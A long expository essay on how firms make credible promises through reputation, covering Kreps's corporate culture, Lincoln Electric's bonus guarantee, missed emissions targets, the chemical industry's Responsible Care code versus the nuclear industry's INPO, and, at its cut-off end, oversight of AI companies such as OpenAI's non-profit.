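The firm does not have to meet the same outsider each time. A shop that never sees a customer twice still loses business if later customers hear that it mistreated earlier ones. But an honest firm can look dishonest, for example when a good product breaks. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, works out how customers should respond. Using the trust game's numbers, suppose δ is 0.9 and one honest round in ten looks like abuse. If customers leave forever after the first bad outcome, an honest firm is worth about 53, compared with 100 if they could see its conduct. If they stay away for only one round, it is worth about 92. Abuse is still less profitable, because it brings in 15 now and about 74 from later rounds, or 89 in all. Customers will sometimes punish an innocent firm this way, but if they forgave every bad outcome, the firm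 would have no reason to behave honestly.

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler applied similar reasoning to prices in 1981. Suppose a well-made product costs 6 to make and a shoddy one costs 2, and customers can tell them apart only after buying. If competition pushes the price down to 6, an honest maker earns no profit, so it has nothing to lose by cheating and can gain 4 by selling one shoddy unit. With δ at 0.9, honesty is worthwhile only if the price is at least about 6.44, because an extra 0.44 in every later round is worth about 4 today. Customers therefore have to pay a premium over cost to be confident of quality, and they should be suspicious of a seller who doesn't charge one.

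A premium would normally attract new sellers until it disappeared. Klein and Leffler argued that sellers instead compete it away by spending on signs, fittings and advertising that are worth nothing if the business fails. Cabral shows that some spending like this is necessary, because if a new name cost nothing, a seller could cheat, close down and reopen under another. In the example, a start-up cost of about 4.44 just removes the gain from doing so, and a premium of 0.44 in every round just repays that cost. Burning money could not prove honesty in the one-shot game, but it helps here because a seller who cheats has to burn it again to reopen.

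### A name that outlives its owner

But owners retire, and an owner in the last year of business would gain 5 by abusing customers' trust. Kreps dealt with this by separating the firm from the people who run it. Suppose each owner runs the firm for one round, buying its name from the previous owner and selling it to the next. Customers trust any firm whose name has no record of abuse. An owner who honours their trust gets 10 plus the price of an unspoiled name, and one who abuses it gets 15 plus the price of a spoiled name. The owner will honour customers' trust if an unspoiled name sells for at least 5 more than a spoiled one.

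The next owner will pay for the name because customers will trust whoever holds it. If buyers bid its price up to everything the name will earn, they pay 10/(1 − δ), which is 15 when δ is one third. An owner who will receive that 15 a round later values it at 5 today, just enough to make honoring customers' trust worthwhile. An owner who stays for one round therefore has the same incentive as one who stays forever. Itoh considers this one of Kreps's main contributions because it gives a reason for firms to exist as something more than the individuals in them.

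The argument works less well for hired managers, who do not sell the name when they leave. Giving them shares helps only if an abuse has lowered the share price by the time they can sell. Similarly, if an owner sells before an abuse comes to light, the buyer bears the loss.

### A principle that outsiders can check

So far, everyone has known what counts as abuse. Kreps was more interested in events that nobody foresaw, and he thought economists still lacked the tools to deal with them. When such an event occurs, employees and customers can punish a breach only if they know what the firm should have done. Kreps suggested that a firm adopts a general principle for such events and becomes known for following it. He used "corporate culture" to mean this principle and the ways the firm teaches it to people. In a passage that Itoh quotes, Kreps describes culture as "how things are done, and how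 they are meant to be done". Employees need to know the principle to check whether their superiors follow it.

Kreps's theory favours simple principles. In *Norms and the theory of the firm*, Hart gives the example of a company that promises not to lay off workers unless "things are really bad". A court could not easily enforce that promise, and workers may disagree with their employer about whether things are bad enough. A promise never to lay anyone off will sometimes mean keeping workers who have nothing to do, but anyone can see whether the company has kept it. Kreps expected firms to apply a principle even where it fits badly, because every exception, however sensible, makes a breach harder to recognise.

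Suppose a firm earns 10 a round under a flexible rule, but only three breaches in ten are detected. Under a rigid rule it earns 9, but every breach is detected. With δ at 0.6, future trust is worth 15 under the flexible rule. Cheating gains the firm 5 and carries a three in ten chance of losing that trust, an expected loss of 4.5, so the firm cheats. Under the rigid rule, cheating gains 6, but the firm is certain to lose future trust worth 13.5, so it keeps its promise. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in *The Value of Corporate Culture*, similarly argue that when colleagues enforce a norm by shunning people who break it, the norm has to be coarse enough for them to spot violations.

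A firm's reputation also depends on many people outsiders never see. Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, points out that a car buyer does not know which workers built the car. The buyer judges the manufacturer, which can observe its workers and dismiss those who would damage its reputation.

Tirole's model also shows how a group can lose its reputation for a long time. A temporary opportunity leads many members to cheat. Outsiders learn about some of the cheating but can't reliably tell who took part, so they become suspicious of everyone. People who join later face that suspicion however they behave, so they gain little from honesty and cheat too. The suspicion can therefore outlast everyone who caused it. In the model, a short crackdown does not undo the damage, because outsiders need to see a long enough run of honest conduct. Tirole offered this as an example and had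 no general proof that reputations fall faster than they recover. If he is right, though, a new chief executive who wants to reform a disgraced company may find that good behaviour brings little benefit for years.

### Promises that people believe but do not understand

Gibbons and Henderson distinguish two problems that a relational contract has to solve. Credibility is whether others believe the promise, and clarity is whether they understand it. At Toyota, for example, workers can pull a cord that may stop the assembly line. They need to trust that supervisors will not punish them for using it, and they need to know which problems are serious enough to justify pulling it, which no manual could list in full.

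The clarity problem can stay hidden for years. The Swiss bank Credit Suisse took control of the American investment bank First Boston, which became CS First Boston. All investment banks did poorly in the first two years, and CS First Boston paid low bonuses, similar to those at other banks. In the third year it did better than before but worse than its competitors, and its bonuses rose but were lower than theirs. The bankers believed the policy had always been to match the market, while the Swiss owners believed it had been to pay for performance. Neither side had discovered the disagreement earlier because both policies had led to the same bonuses in the first two years. Credit Suisse kept to its own policy, and many prominent bankers left.

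Each side could sincerely accuse the other of changing the deal. According to Gibbons, Williamson suggested in a conversation in 2002 that relational contracts are "deals that start when you sign them". Such disagreements are a difficulty for the theory of reputation, because a firm that acts on its own reading of a promise may suffer the same punishment as one that cheats.

### Lincoln Electric

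Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment in Cleveland, Ohio, pays its factory workers by the piece. Piece rates alone would encourage people to work fast and neglect everything else, so the company pays a yearly bonus that also reflects each worker's dependability, quality, ideas and cooperation. Gibbons and Henderson report that over several decades the average bonus roughly equalled a worker's piece-rate earnings, and that bonuses took about half of the company's profit before tax and bonuses. No formula determines the total or any worker's share, so management could have paid very little in any year without breaking a written contract.

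Lincoln Electric paid its first bonuses, $131,800 in all, in 1934, according to the Encyclopedia of Cleveland History. In 1958 it began to guarantee its workers' jobs, and they agreed to accept changes in their duties and hours. Time's profile *Lincoln Electric* reports that the guarantee covered full-time employees with at least three years' service. They had no sick days or holidays and paid for their own health insurance.

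The workers' concessions made the guarantee cheaper to keep. Sales fell 40 per cent in 18 months in the early 1980s, according to *Creative Management Transforms People into Profits* by Donald Hastings, who was then in charge of sales and later became chief executive. The company cut the factory week from 54 hours to 30 and trained 68 volunteers from the factory and offices as salespeople, who brought in about $2.8 million of new business. It laid nobody off. Workers presumably lost a good deal of pay, but the guarantee covered their jobs and not their income.

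Lincoln faced a harder test abroad. To protect itself from another recession, it expanded until it had 22 plants in 15 countries, according to Case Western Reserve University. It borrowed heavily to do this. Lincoln Electric's *Form 10-K* (1994), its annual report to American regulators, shows long-term debt rising from $30 million in 1989 to $221 million in 1992. Europe then went into recession, and the company lost $45.8 million in 1992 and $38.1 million in 1993. Hastings recalls learning, 24 minutes after he became chief executive in 1992, that the company was about to break the terms of its bank loans.

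Meanwhile, Cleveland was earning record profits. When all the factories were in Cleveland, nobody had needed to ask whether a fair bonus meant a share of Cleveland's profit or of the whole company's. Management based the bonus on Cleveland's results and borrowed money to pay it, though it could plausibly have argued that a company with losses had nothing to share.

In 1993, Lincoln Electric's 2,675 workers shared a bonus of $55 million. The company lost $47 million before tax that year, so it would have made a small profit without the bonus if all else had stayed the same. The dividend fell from $1.26 a share in 1990 to 72 cents in 1993, and the book value of shareholders' stake fell from $199 million to $143 million in a year.

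Skipping the bonus would have saved the company up to $55 million once. But its workers would have noticed immediately, and the company risked losing the extra effort they put in because they expected a fair bonus. If a dollar next year was worth 90 cents to the company, losing more than about $6 million a year in later profits would have outweighed the saving. That is less than one per cent of its 1993 sales, so even a fairly small loss of goodwill would have made skipping the bonus a mistake.

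The workers' response suggests that the goodwill was valuable. Hastings asked the American factories to raise production to get the company through the crisis. He reports that 450 people gave up 614 weeks of vacation and that sales rose from $1.8 million to $3.1 million a day. Lincoln Electric told investors that its American sales rose only 9.7 per cent in 1993, with more than half of the increase coming from higher prices. Hastings does not date his figures, which may cover a longer period. Even if the increase was closer to the smaller figure, it is hard to imagine people giving up their vacations for a company that had just withheld half their pay.

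Keeping the promise also depended on Lincoln's lenders and perhaps its shareholders. Ten banks lent the company $230 million in March 1993 and agreed to easier terms in November. If the banks had refused, the managers might have had to break the promise, however much they valued it. The Lincoln family still held most of the shares in the early 1990s, according to *Lincoln Electric Co*, a company history. That may have protected the managers from shareholders who wanted the money sooner.

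The promise also had limits that an outsider could easily have missed. It did not cover the about 800 people who lost their jobs when the company closed its German operations and cut production in Brazil and Venezuela.

Lincoln recovered, with record sales and earnings in 1994. According to figures relayed by the journalist Paul Solman, the bonus averaged $34,000 for 2012, and the company had by then gone 64 years without lay-offs. Gibbons and Henderson acknowledge that they chose Lincoln and their other main cases for their success. A company that borrowed to pay its workers and then went bankrupt would probably be less famous, so we can't tell from Lincoln how often such a gamble succeeds.

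### Values on the website

In 2011, Guiso and colleagues read the websites of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and recorded the values that each advertised. Of these companies, 85 per cent had a section on corporate culture and 70 per cent mentioned integrity and respect. But companies that gave these values more prominence performed no better. Any company can put the word "integrity" on its website, so the word doesn't distinguish an honest company from a dishonest one.

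Guiso and colleagues then used surveys of employees at more than 1,000 American firms, which included two questions about the integrity of management. The answers did correlate with performance, though modestly. Firms that scored one standard deviation higher on integrity (a standard deviation measures the typical spread between firms) had profitability 0.09 standard deviations higher and a stock market valuation, relative to assets, 0.19 standard deviations higher. Happy employees may praise everything about their employer, so the researchers also controlled for answers to unrelated statements, such as whether the workplace was physically safe, and the relationship remained.

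They do not claim to prove that integrity causes success. Success could easily cause integrity instead, because a profitable firm has less reason to break its word. Employees of a firm that has never had a bad year may also think well of its managers without having seen them tested.

Publicly traded firms scored 0.21 standard deviations lower on integrity than similar private ones. One possible reason is that share prices are slow to reflect the value of integrity, so managers who want a high share price now will invest too little in it. Guiso and colleagues also found lower integrity at firms where one shareholder owned at least 5 per cent, which makes it harder to attribute Lincoln's conduct to family control.

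### Breaches that nobody notices

An emissions target is more specific than a promise of integrity because it states an amount and a date. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) examined 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. They took the targets from the largest collection of companies' climate disclosures. They kept only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of a firm's direct emissions or most of the emissions from the energy it bought.

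| What happened to the target | Companies | Companies whose outcome the media covered |
|---|---|---|
| Company met it | 633 | 48 |
| Company missed it | 88 | 3 |
| Company stopped reporting on it | 320 | 0 |

Finland's national airline, Finnair, for example, did not mention its 2020 climate target in its financial statements for that year, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). It had set new targets for 2025 and 2045 instead. Some companies that stopped reporting on a target were replacing it with a more ambitious one. But where Jiang and colleagues could calculate the result from a company's own emissions data, 63 per cent of the dropped targets would have been missed.

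Jiang and colleagues found no significant fall in the share prices of companies that missed their targets. Nor did they find more critical media coverage, lower environmental ratings overall, or more environmental proposals from shareholders. With only 88 such companies, the tests could have been unable to detect a small penalty. Companies had gained better ratings and more favourable coverage when they announced the targets, and they apparently kept these benefits whether or not they met the targets.

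The three companies whose failures reached the media were FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan. All three had admitted in their own reports that they missed their targets. Around the time of the articles, Kraft Heinz's shares did about 5.8 per cent worse than expected and FedEx's about 4.2 per cent worse. Two cases prove little, since other news may have moved the shares, but they suggest that investors might care about missed targets if they knew of them.

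If media coverage were the only way to get caught, the chance of detection would be 3 in 88. To be deterred, a company would have to expect to lose about 29 times what it saved by missing its target. It could reduce the chance of detection further by keeping quiet, and only 26 of the 78 sustainability reports that Jiang and colleagues found for these companies acknowledged the failure. Targets disappeared more often in countries that required environmental disclosure or put a price on carbon. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may have found it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it openly.

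### Distrust, last rounds and large temptations

The theory also doesn't easily explain how trust begins. If outsiders expect a firm to abuse their trust, they stay away, and the firm has no reputation to protect. It would therefore abuse anyone who did trust it, so the outsiders' suspicion is justified. This outcome is just as consistent with the payoffs as the one in which everybody behaves well. *Kreps (1990)* (2016), an online summary of Kreps's chapter, calls the good outcome the most fragile. A firm's name is fragile in the same way, because it has a price only as long as each buyer expects the next one to pay for it.

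The threat of punishment may not be credible either. Hart points out that a supplier who stops dealing with a customer for breaking an agreement also loses that customer's business. Both would gain by continuing to trade, and a customer who expects this has less reason to keep the agreement. Outsiders who depend on a company's product are in a similar position to the supplier.

If everyone knows which round is the last, the firm will cheat in it, and trust then unravels back to the first round, as in Schelling's Red Cross example. Hart notes that even a small chance of facing someone who always keeps promises can prevent this, since others will imitate that person for most of the game. But the result depends heavily on which unusual types of people one assumes might exist.

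In practice, a firm rarely knows which round will be its last. It may only learn that its prospects have worsened. If the chance of bankruptcy lowers δ from 0.9 to 0.3, its customers' future trust is worth about 4.3 instead of 90, and a gain of 5 is enough to make it cheat. By then, the firm may also be unable to sell its name for much.

A single large temptation can have the same effect on a healthy firm. With δ at 0.9, the firm will resist a gain of 5 or 50 but not one of 100. Gibbons and Henderson show that outsiders may still reasonably trust such a firm until the large temptation arrives. They cite a study by Guriev and colleagues of foreign-owned oil assets in 161 countries from 1960 to 2006, a period with 98 nationalisations. Governments were more likely to break their word and seize the assets when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak, that is, when the gain was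 large and the likely penalty was small.

People who foresee such temptations can sometimes limit what they have at stake. In one of Cabral's models, a lender makes smaller loans when business is bad, because a borrower who would earn little from investing the money is more tempted to run off with it. The borrower then repays the smaller loan, and larger loans can resume when business improves. The neighbours of a chemical plant can limit their risk only by moving away.

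## Industry codes of conduct: chemicals and nuclear power

In December 1984 a gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputations of other chemical companies. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Industry polls suggested that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. A company with a spotless record could therefore lose its reputation because of another company's accident, much as newcomers in Tirole's model inherit the suspicion that older colleagues earned.

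*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) collects similar cases from other industries. When one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1 per cent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall.

A shared reputation gives each company a reason to leave the work to others. Suppose an industry has 100 equal companies, and each clean-up costs the company 5 but earns the industry 20 in goodwill, spread evenly. If all the companies clean up, each gains 20 and pays 5. But a company that skips its clean-up saves 5 and loses only 0.2, its share of the goodwill from that clean-up. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone is better off if all contribute, but each does better by not contributing. A company that made up 30 per cent of the industry would collect 6 of the 20, more than the clean-up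 cost, so it would clean up whatever the others did. King and Lenox think Du Pont was in roughly this position.

An industry can try to solve the problem with a code of conduct, a written set of rules that a firm or an industry adopts for itself. The operators of America's nuclear power stations did this in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American chemical companies did the same later, after Bhopal.

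### Who wrote the rules and who checked them

The chemical industry's code is called Responsible Care. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched it in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. Every member had to adopt ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed over 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have certain procedures but set no limits on pollution. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", and King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices.

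Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law also limited its power to punish members.

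The nuclear companies set up a separate body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which writes standards for running a plant and inspects every nuclear station in the country. Its inspection teams include experienced staff on loan from other companies' plants, who know where to look for problems. INPO then rates each plant. It does not publish the ratings, but it shows them to the companies' chief executives when they meet, so each learns how the others have done. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

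| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rules | The chemical companies' trade association | An institute founded by the nuclear companies |
| Who inspected | Each company assessed itself, and from 1996 other companies could review its management | Teams from INPO and other nuclear companies |
| What outsiders could see | Company policies, at least in principle | Almost nothing about individual plants |
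| What a violator stood to lose | Its membership, though the association expelled nobody | Its standing with other chief executives, cheaper insurance and possibly its permission to operate |

Responsible Care required members to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, tested this by calling 192 member plants and asking nine questions about their policies. According to Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, 58 per cent responded, and only 17 per cent of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, two years after the association introduced reviews by other companies, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information the code required.

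### Why companies with something to hide join

A code without enforcement can attract dirty companies more than clean ones. Membership is worth more to a dirty company because it has more critics to reassure. It would also have to spend more to follow the rules, but without enforcement it can join and ignore them. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

| | Clean company | Dirty company |
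|---|---|---|
| Value of being a member | 3 | 6 |
| Membership fee | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of following the rules | 1 | 8 |
| Net gain if the association enforces the rules | 1 | −3 |
| Net gain if it does not, and the company ignores them | 2 | 5 |

If the association enforces its rules, only the clean company joins, so outsiders can infer that a member is clean. If it doesn't, both companies join and the dirty one gains more. Economists call this adverse selection, which means that an offer attracts the people its makers would prefer to keep out. The problem can get worse over time. Suppose outsiders realise that membership proves little, and its value falls by 2.5 for both companies. The clean company would then lose 0.5 by belonging and would leave, while the dirty one would still gain 2.5 and stay.

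King and Lenox found the first part of this pattern. In 1990, companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care if their plants polluted more than others of the same size and type, or if they worked in dirtier branches of the industry. Large and well-known companies were also more likely to belong, as one would expect if they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. The researchers measured how well known a company was by asking business students whether they recognised its name or brands. But they found no sign that clean companies left or dirty ones rushed to join between 1991 and 1996. Well-known companies may have had reasons to stay that the clean company in my invented example lacks.

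Members also received fewer planned visits from federal workplace safety inspectors than non-members, and possibly gentler ones, according to Li and Khanna (2018) in *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?* Planned visits matter here because a plant's current performance does not trigger them. The overall chance of an inspection was no lower, since inspectors also respond to accidents and complaints. Even so, membership seems to have brought some relief from scrutiny, which most benefits companies that would do badly under it.

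### What happened to pollution

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which plants report their emissions, to find out whether the code changed behaviour. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. It included 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and they owned about a third of the plants.

The researchers weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a simple total in pounds would have counted a food colouring the same as a chemical weapon. They based each weight on the smallest spill that a company must report to the government. That threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals, such as arsenic, and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally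 emit in a given year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that amount. A company's score was the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more.

From 1990 to 1996, members improved their scores more slowly than comparable non-members. The yearly difference was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation, but the programme was meant to speed up improvement. The pattern was similar for total emissions. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points compared with the late 1980s, while members' rose by less than 2.

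The evidence that the code worsened members' performance is weaker than the evidence that it failed to improve it. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap in scores was no longer statistically significant. That test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half during these years, so members were reducing their emissions, but no faster than other companies. Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

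A harder problem is that companies chose whether to join. If the ones that joined found it hardest to cut pollution, they would have improved slowly with or without the code. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the code's effect from the reasons for joining by looking for factors that made a company more likely to join but did not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying.

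An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If Dow comes under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, it will have to do some of the work that Responsible Care requires, so joining becomes cheaper. That makes all of Dow's plants more likely to be in the programme, including one in Louisiana, where the New Jersey pressure has no direct effect. The researchers can compare plants that are in the programme for such outside reasons with similar plants that are not. They also used, in the same way, membership of the trade association before Responsible Care existed and how common membership was in each branch of the industry.

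Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 per cent, based on data from 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4 per cent a year, so this increase would offset about four years of progress.

The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey doesn't help it in Louisiana. If it does help, the estimate should make the code look more effective than it was, which makes an increase in pollution more striking. But a badly run company might have dirty plants everywhere, which could make the code look less effective. The earlier draft, which used fewer plants and measured pollution relative to the number of employees, found an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in some versions of the analysis and no clear effect in others. The size of the increase is therefore doubtful, but none of this work found that the code reduced pollution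 on average.

A code might make pollution worse through what economists call moral hazard: once a company has joined, it may face less pressure from critics and make less effort than before. King and Lenox describe the code as a possible "smoke screen" because it made companies look alike to outsiders. They also point out that chemical companies wanted the public's opinion of them to recover, whereas fishermen who agree to limit their catch need the fish to recover. A trade association can try to improve public opinion without reducing pollution.

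Barnett and King's results fit this explanation. Accidents at one chemical company did more harm to other companies after a major industry crisis, and less after Responsible Care began. The code apparently gave companies some of the protection they wanted, even though the pollution studies found no matching improvement in their conduct.

### Accidents and outside auditors

The results for accidents are more favourable. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) applied a similar method to 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave an estimate of only 0.66 per 100 plants. Both methods showed a benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

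The keeping condition may help explain why the same code might have reduced accidents but not pollution. An explosion is hard to hide, and it destroys the company's own equipment and injures its workers. Routine emissions mostly harm other people, who may never learn the source. A company that breaks a promise on safety is therefore more likely to be caught (a higher q) and has more to lose (a higher L) than one that breaks a promise on pollution. Companies already wanted to avoid accidents, so good advice from other members may have been enough to reduce them.

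The benefit may not have lasted. In a 2014 paper, Li and colleagues found no significant reduction in accidents among members between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that the code may have helped mainly in its early years, or that other companies caught up.

By then the association had responded to its critics by approving, in 2002, a rule that independent auditors must certify every member. The rule took effect in 2005, and members had to obtain their first certificate by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years. Two studies covering 1996 to 2010 found little sign that the rule worked, although it had seemed to supply the missing enforcement. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party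 certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

A likely reason is that the auditors certified management practices. They could confirm that a company had procedures for setting goals and reviewing its progress, but a company with excellent procedures could still set modest goals. Certification made it easier to catch members that lacked the right procedures, but did much less to catch heavy polluters.

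Expulsion was also a weak threat. Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, notes that companies can enjoy many of an association's benefits, such as its lobbying, without belonging to it. An expelled company would have suffered some embarrassment but kept many of these benefits.

### Hostages of each other

INPO's founding chairman recalled what the industry realised after Three Mile Island: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." The companies feared that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against nuclear power and close every plant. The political scientist Joseph Rees took the title of his 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, from this remark. Williamson's refiners exchanged hostages by choice, whereas the nuclear companies' plants became hostages because the public judged them together.

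Nuclear operators had a strong reason to watch one another, because an accident at one plant could close them all. Suppose 50 companies each own a plant worth 1,000, and one of them can save 15 a year by neglecting maintenance, which adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of an accident that would close every plant. That company's expected loss is only 10 a year, so it neglects maintenance. But the other 49 expect to lose a total of 490 a year, and would gladly pay for inspections and a way to punish it. A chemical company whose rival has an accident might see its shares fall for a while, which is a much weaker reason to pay for inspectors.

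INPO also puts pressure on the people who make the decisions. A bad rating embarrasses the chief executive in front of people whose opinion matters to him, whereas a fine falls on the company. Claims Journal (2010), an insurance news site, attributed INPO's success to chief executives' involvement and tough, private reviews rather than to fines or public embarrassment.

Privacy keeps outsiders from checking INPO's work. In 1984 campaigners asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, for reports that INPO had voluntarily given it. The regulator refused, and according to the Department of Justice, the first court to hear the case agreed that releasing the reports would make such information harder to obtain. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) summarises the appeal court's final ruling, which also allowed the regulator to keep the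 reports secret. The reports drew on candid comments from plant employees, who might say less if their words could be made public. Secrecy therefore probably helps inspectors find problems, but people living near a plant have to trust INPO and the regulator to act on them.

Unlike INPO, the regulator can order a plant to close. Rees called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the regulator inspected the plant and ordered a shutdown.

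The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had problems going back to at least 1984, and both INPO and the regulator were increasingly worried about them. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, tried to fix them and failed. In March 1987 the regulator shut down both reactors because of misconduct by the operators, some of whom had slept on duty. The company's president resigned in February 1988 after a report in which INPO called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group. INPO could evidently help to end an executive's career, but years of private pressure had not made the plant safe before the regulator shut it down.

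### How much credit INPO deserves

American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and over 90 per cent in the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal. Rees considered INPO highly successful. *Nuclear the example for safety culture* (World Nuclear News, 2010) reported that INPO's leaders explained their methods to the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion. The commission then held INPO up as a model for the oil industry, according to *Nuclear power a leader in safety* (World Nuclear News). The commission also listed the chemical industry among those that had transformed their safety through peer organisations, but the studies of Responsible Care do not support so strong a claim.

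Running time is an imperfect measure of safety. A well-maintained plant breaks down less often, but an owner can also keep a plant running when it should stop for repairs. Running time was probably also low at the start, because owners had to make changes to their plants after the accident. INPO was also only one of several changes. The regulator tightened its rules, operators gained decades of experience, and many states later opened their electricity markets to competition, which rewarded owners for keeping their reactors running.

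Researchers could compare members of Responsible Care with chemical companies that stayed out, but they cannot do this for INPO because every operator belongs. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in their draft that a programme's effect is hard to identify when nearly all the firms in an industry adopt it at once. Rees's account shows in detail how INPO could have made plants safer, and it plausibly did, but nobody can say how much of the improvement would have happened without it.

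It is also unclear how many industries could copy INPO. King and Lenox note that it had fewer companies to supervise and regulation limited competition between them. A company that sells electricity in its own territory loses little by teaching another how to run a reactor safely. Chemical companies may be less willing to share what they know with competitors.

### Companies' own codes

Many companies also write codes for their own employees, covering matters such as bribery, conflicts of interest and the treatment of customers. Such a code has little value to outsiders unless employees follow it, because the employees who must keep the promise are usually not the executives who made it.

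Kaptein and Schwartz (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, reviewed the research on whether these codes work and found conflicting results. *Business codes and unethical behavior* (2009) describes two of the conflicting studies. Farrell, Cobbin and Farrell surveyed 545 employees and 25 managers at eight companies in 2002 and found that codes were ineffective. Adams, Tashchian and Shore surveyed 766 working Americans in 2001 and found that codes reduced violations.

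Kaptein and Schwartz blame the disagreement over whether codes are effective on differing definitions, weak data and methods, and a lack of theory. The definitions alone could explain much of it. One researcher may count a page of values as a code, while another counts only a detailed rulebook. "Effective" might mean that employees break fewer rules, or that they think better of their employer.

The data have problems similar to those in the research on Responsible Care. Companies may adopt a code after a scandal, which would make codes look harmful, or because their managers already care about ethics, which would make them look useful. A code may also teach employees to recognise misconduct they would once have ignored, so they would report more of it in a survey even if their colleagues were behaving better.

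*Toward Effective Codes* (Kaptein, 2011) examined what makes a code of conduct effective. Whether a company had a code explained very little of the unethical behaviour that people observed at work. The full model explained 32 per cent of it by adding the code's content, how often and how well the company communicated it, and whether senior and local managers made it part of how the company worked. Some codes appeared to do harm, perhaps because employees who watch their managers ignore a code conclude that the company's other rules are optional too. Causation could also run the other way, since people who see a lot of misconduct are likely to assume that their managers don't take the code seriously.

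## Handing control to others: OpenAI's non-profit and Anthropic's trust

Under a code of conduct, managers still make each decision, even when their company may gain by breaking the code. Some companies have given people with no financial stake the power to overrule those managers. For instance, if a charity controls a company, the charity's directors earn nothing extra when the company releases a product too early, so they have little reason to allow it.

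The managers still run the company from day to day, and their conduct depends on what they expect the overseers to do. Suppose they would gain 5 by breaking a promise and lose 20 if the overseers stepped in. The overseers learn of half of all breaches, and a is the chance that they then act and succeed. The managers keep the promise if

g ≤ q × a × L.

If overseers are certain to act when a company's leaders break a promise (a = 1), the leaders' expected loss from breaking it is 10, which is more than they would gain, so they keep it. If the chance is only 40% (a = 0.4), the expected loss falls to 4, which is less than the gain, so they break it. Overseers may fail to act because they lack the legal power or the will, or because the leaders can replace them.

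Overseers whom nobody can remove worry investors for the opposite reason. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the brand's social mission to an independent board. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Boycotts followed, seven American states sold pension holdings worth almost $1 billion, and Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, according to Fortune (2026). Unilever was also struggling with rising costs, so the boycotts probably explain only part of the fall. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune that the brand's directors "could do whatever they wanted", whatever the damage to Unilever. He had assumed nobody would copy the arrangement, but OpenAI had a similar one.

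Even that board had less power than it seemed to have. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling the ice cream over the board's objections.

### A promise to help a rival

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. In its tax filings for 2016 and 2017, it said it wanted to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and to share its plans openly (Fortune, 2026). In its filing for 2024, it made neither statement and described its mission only as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

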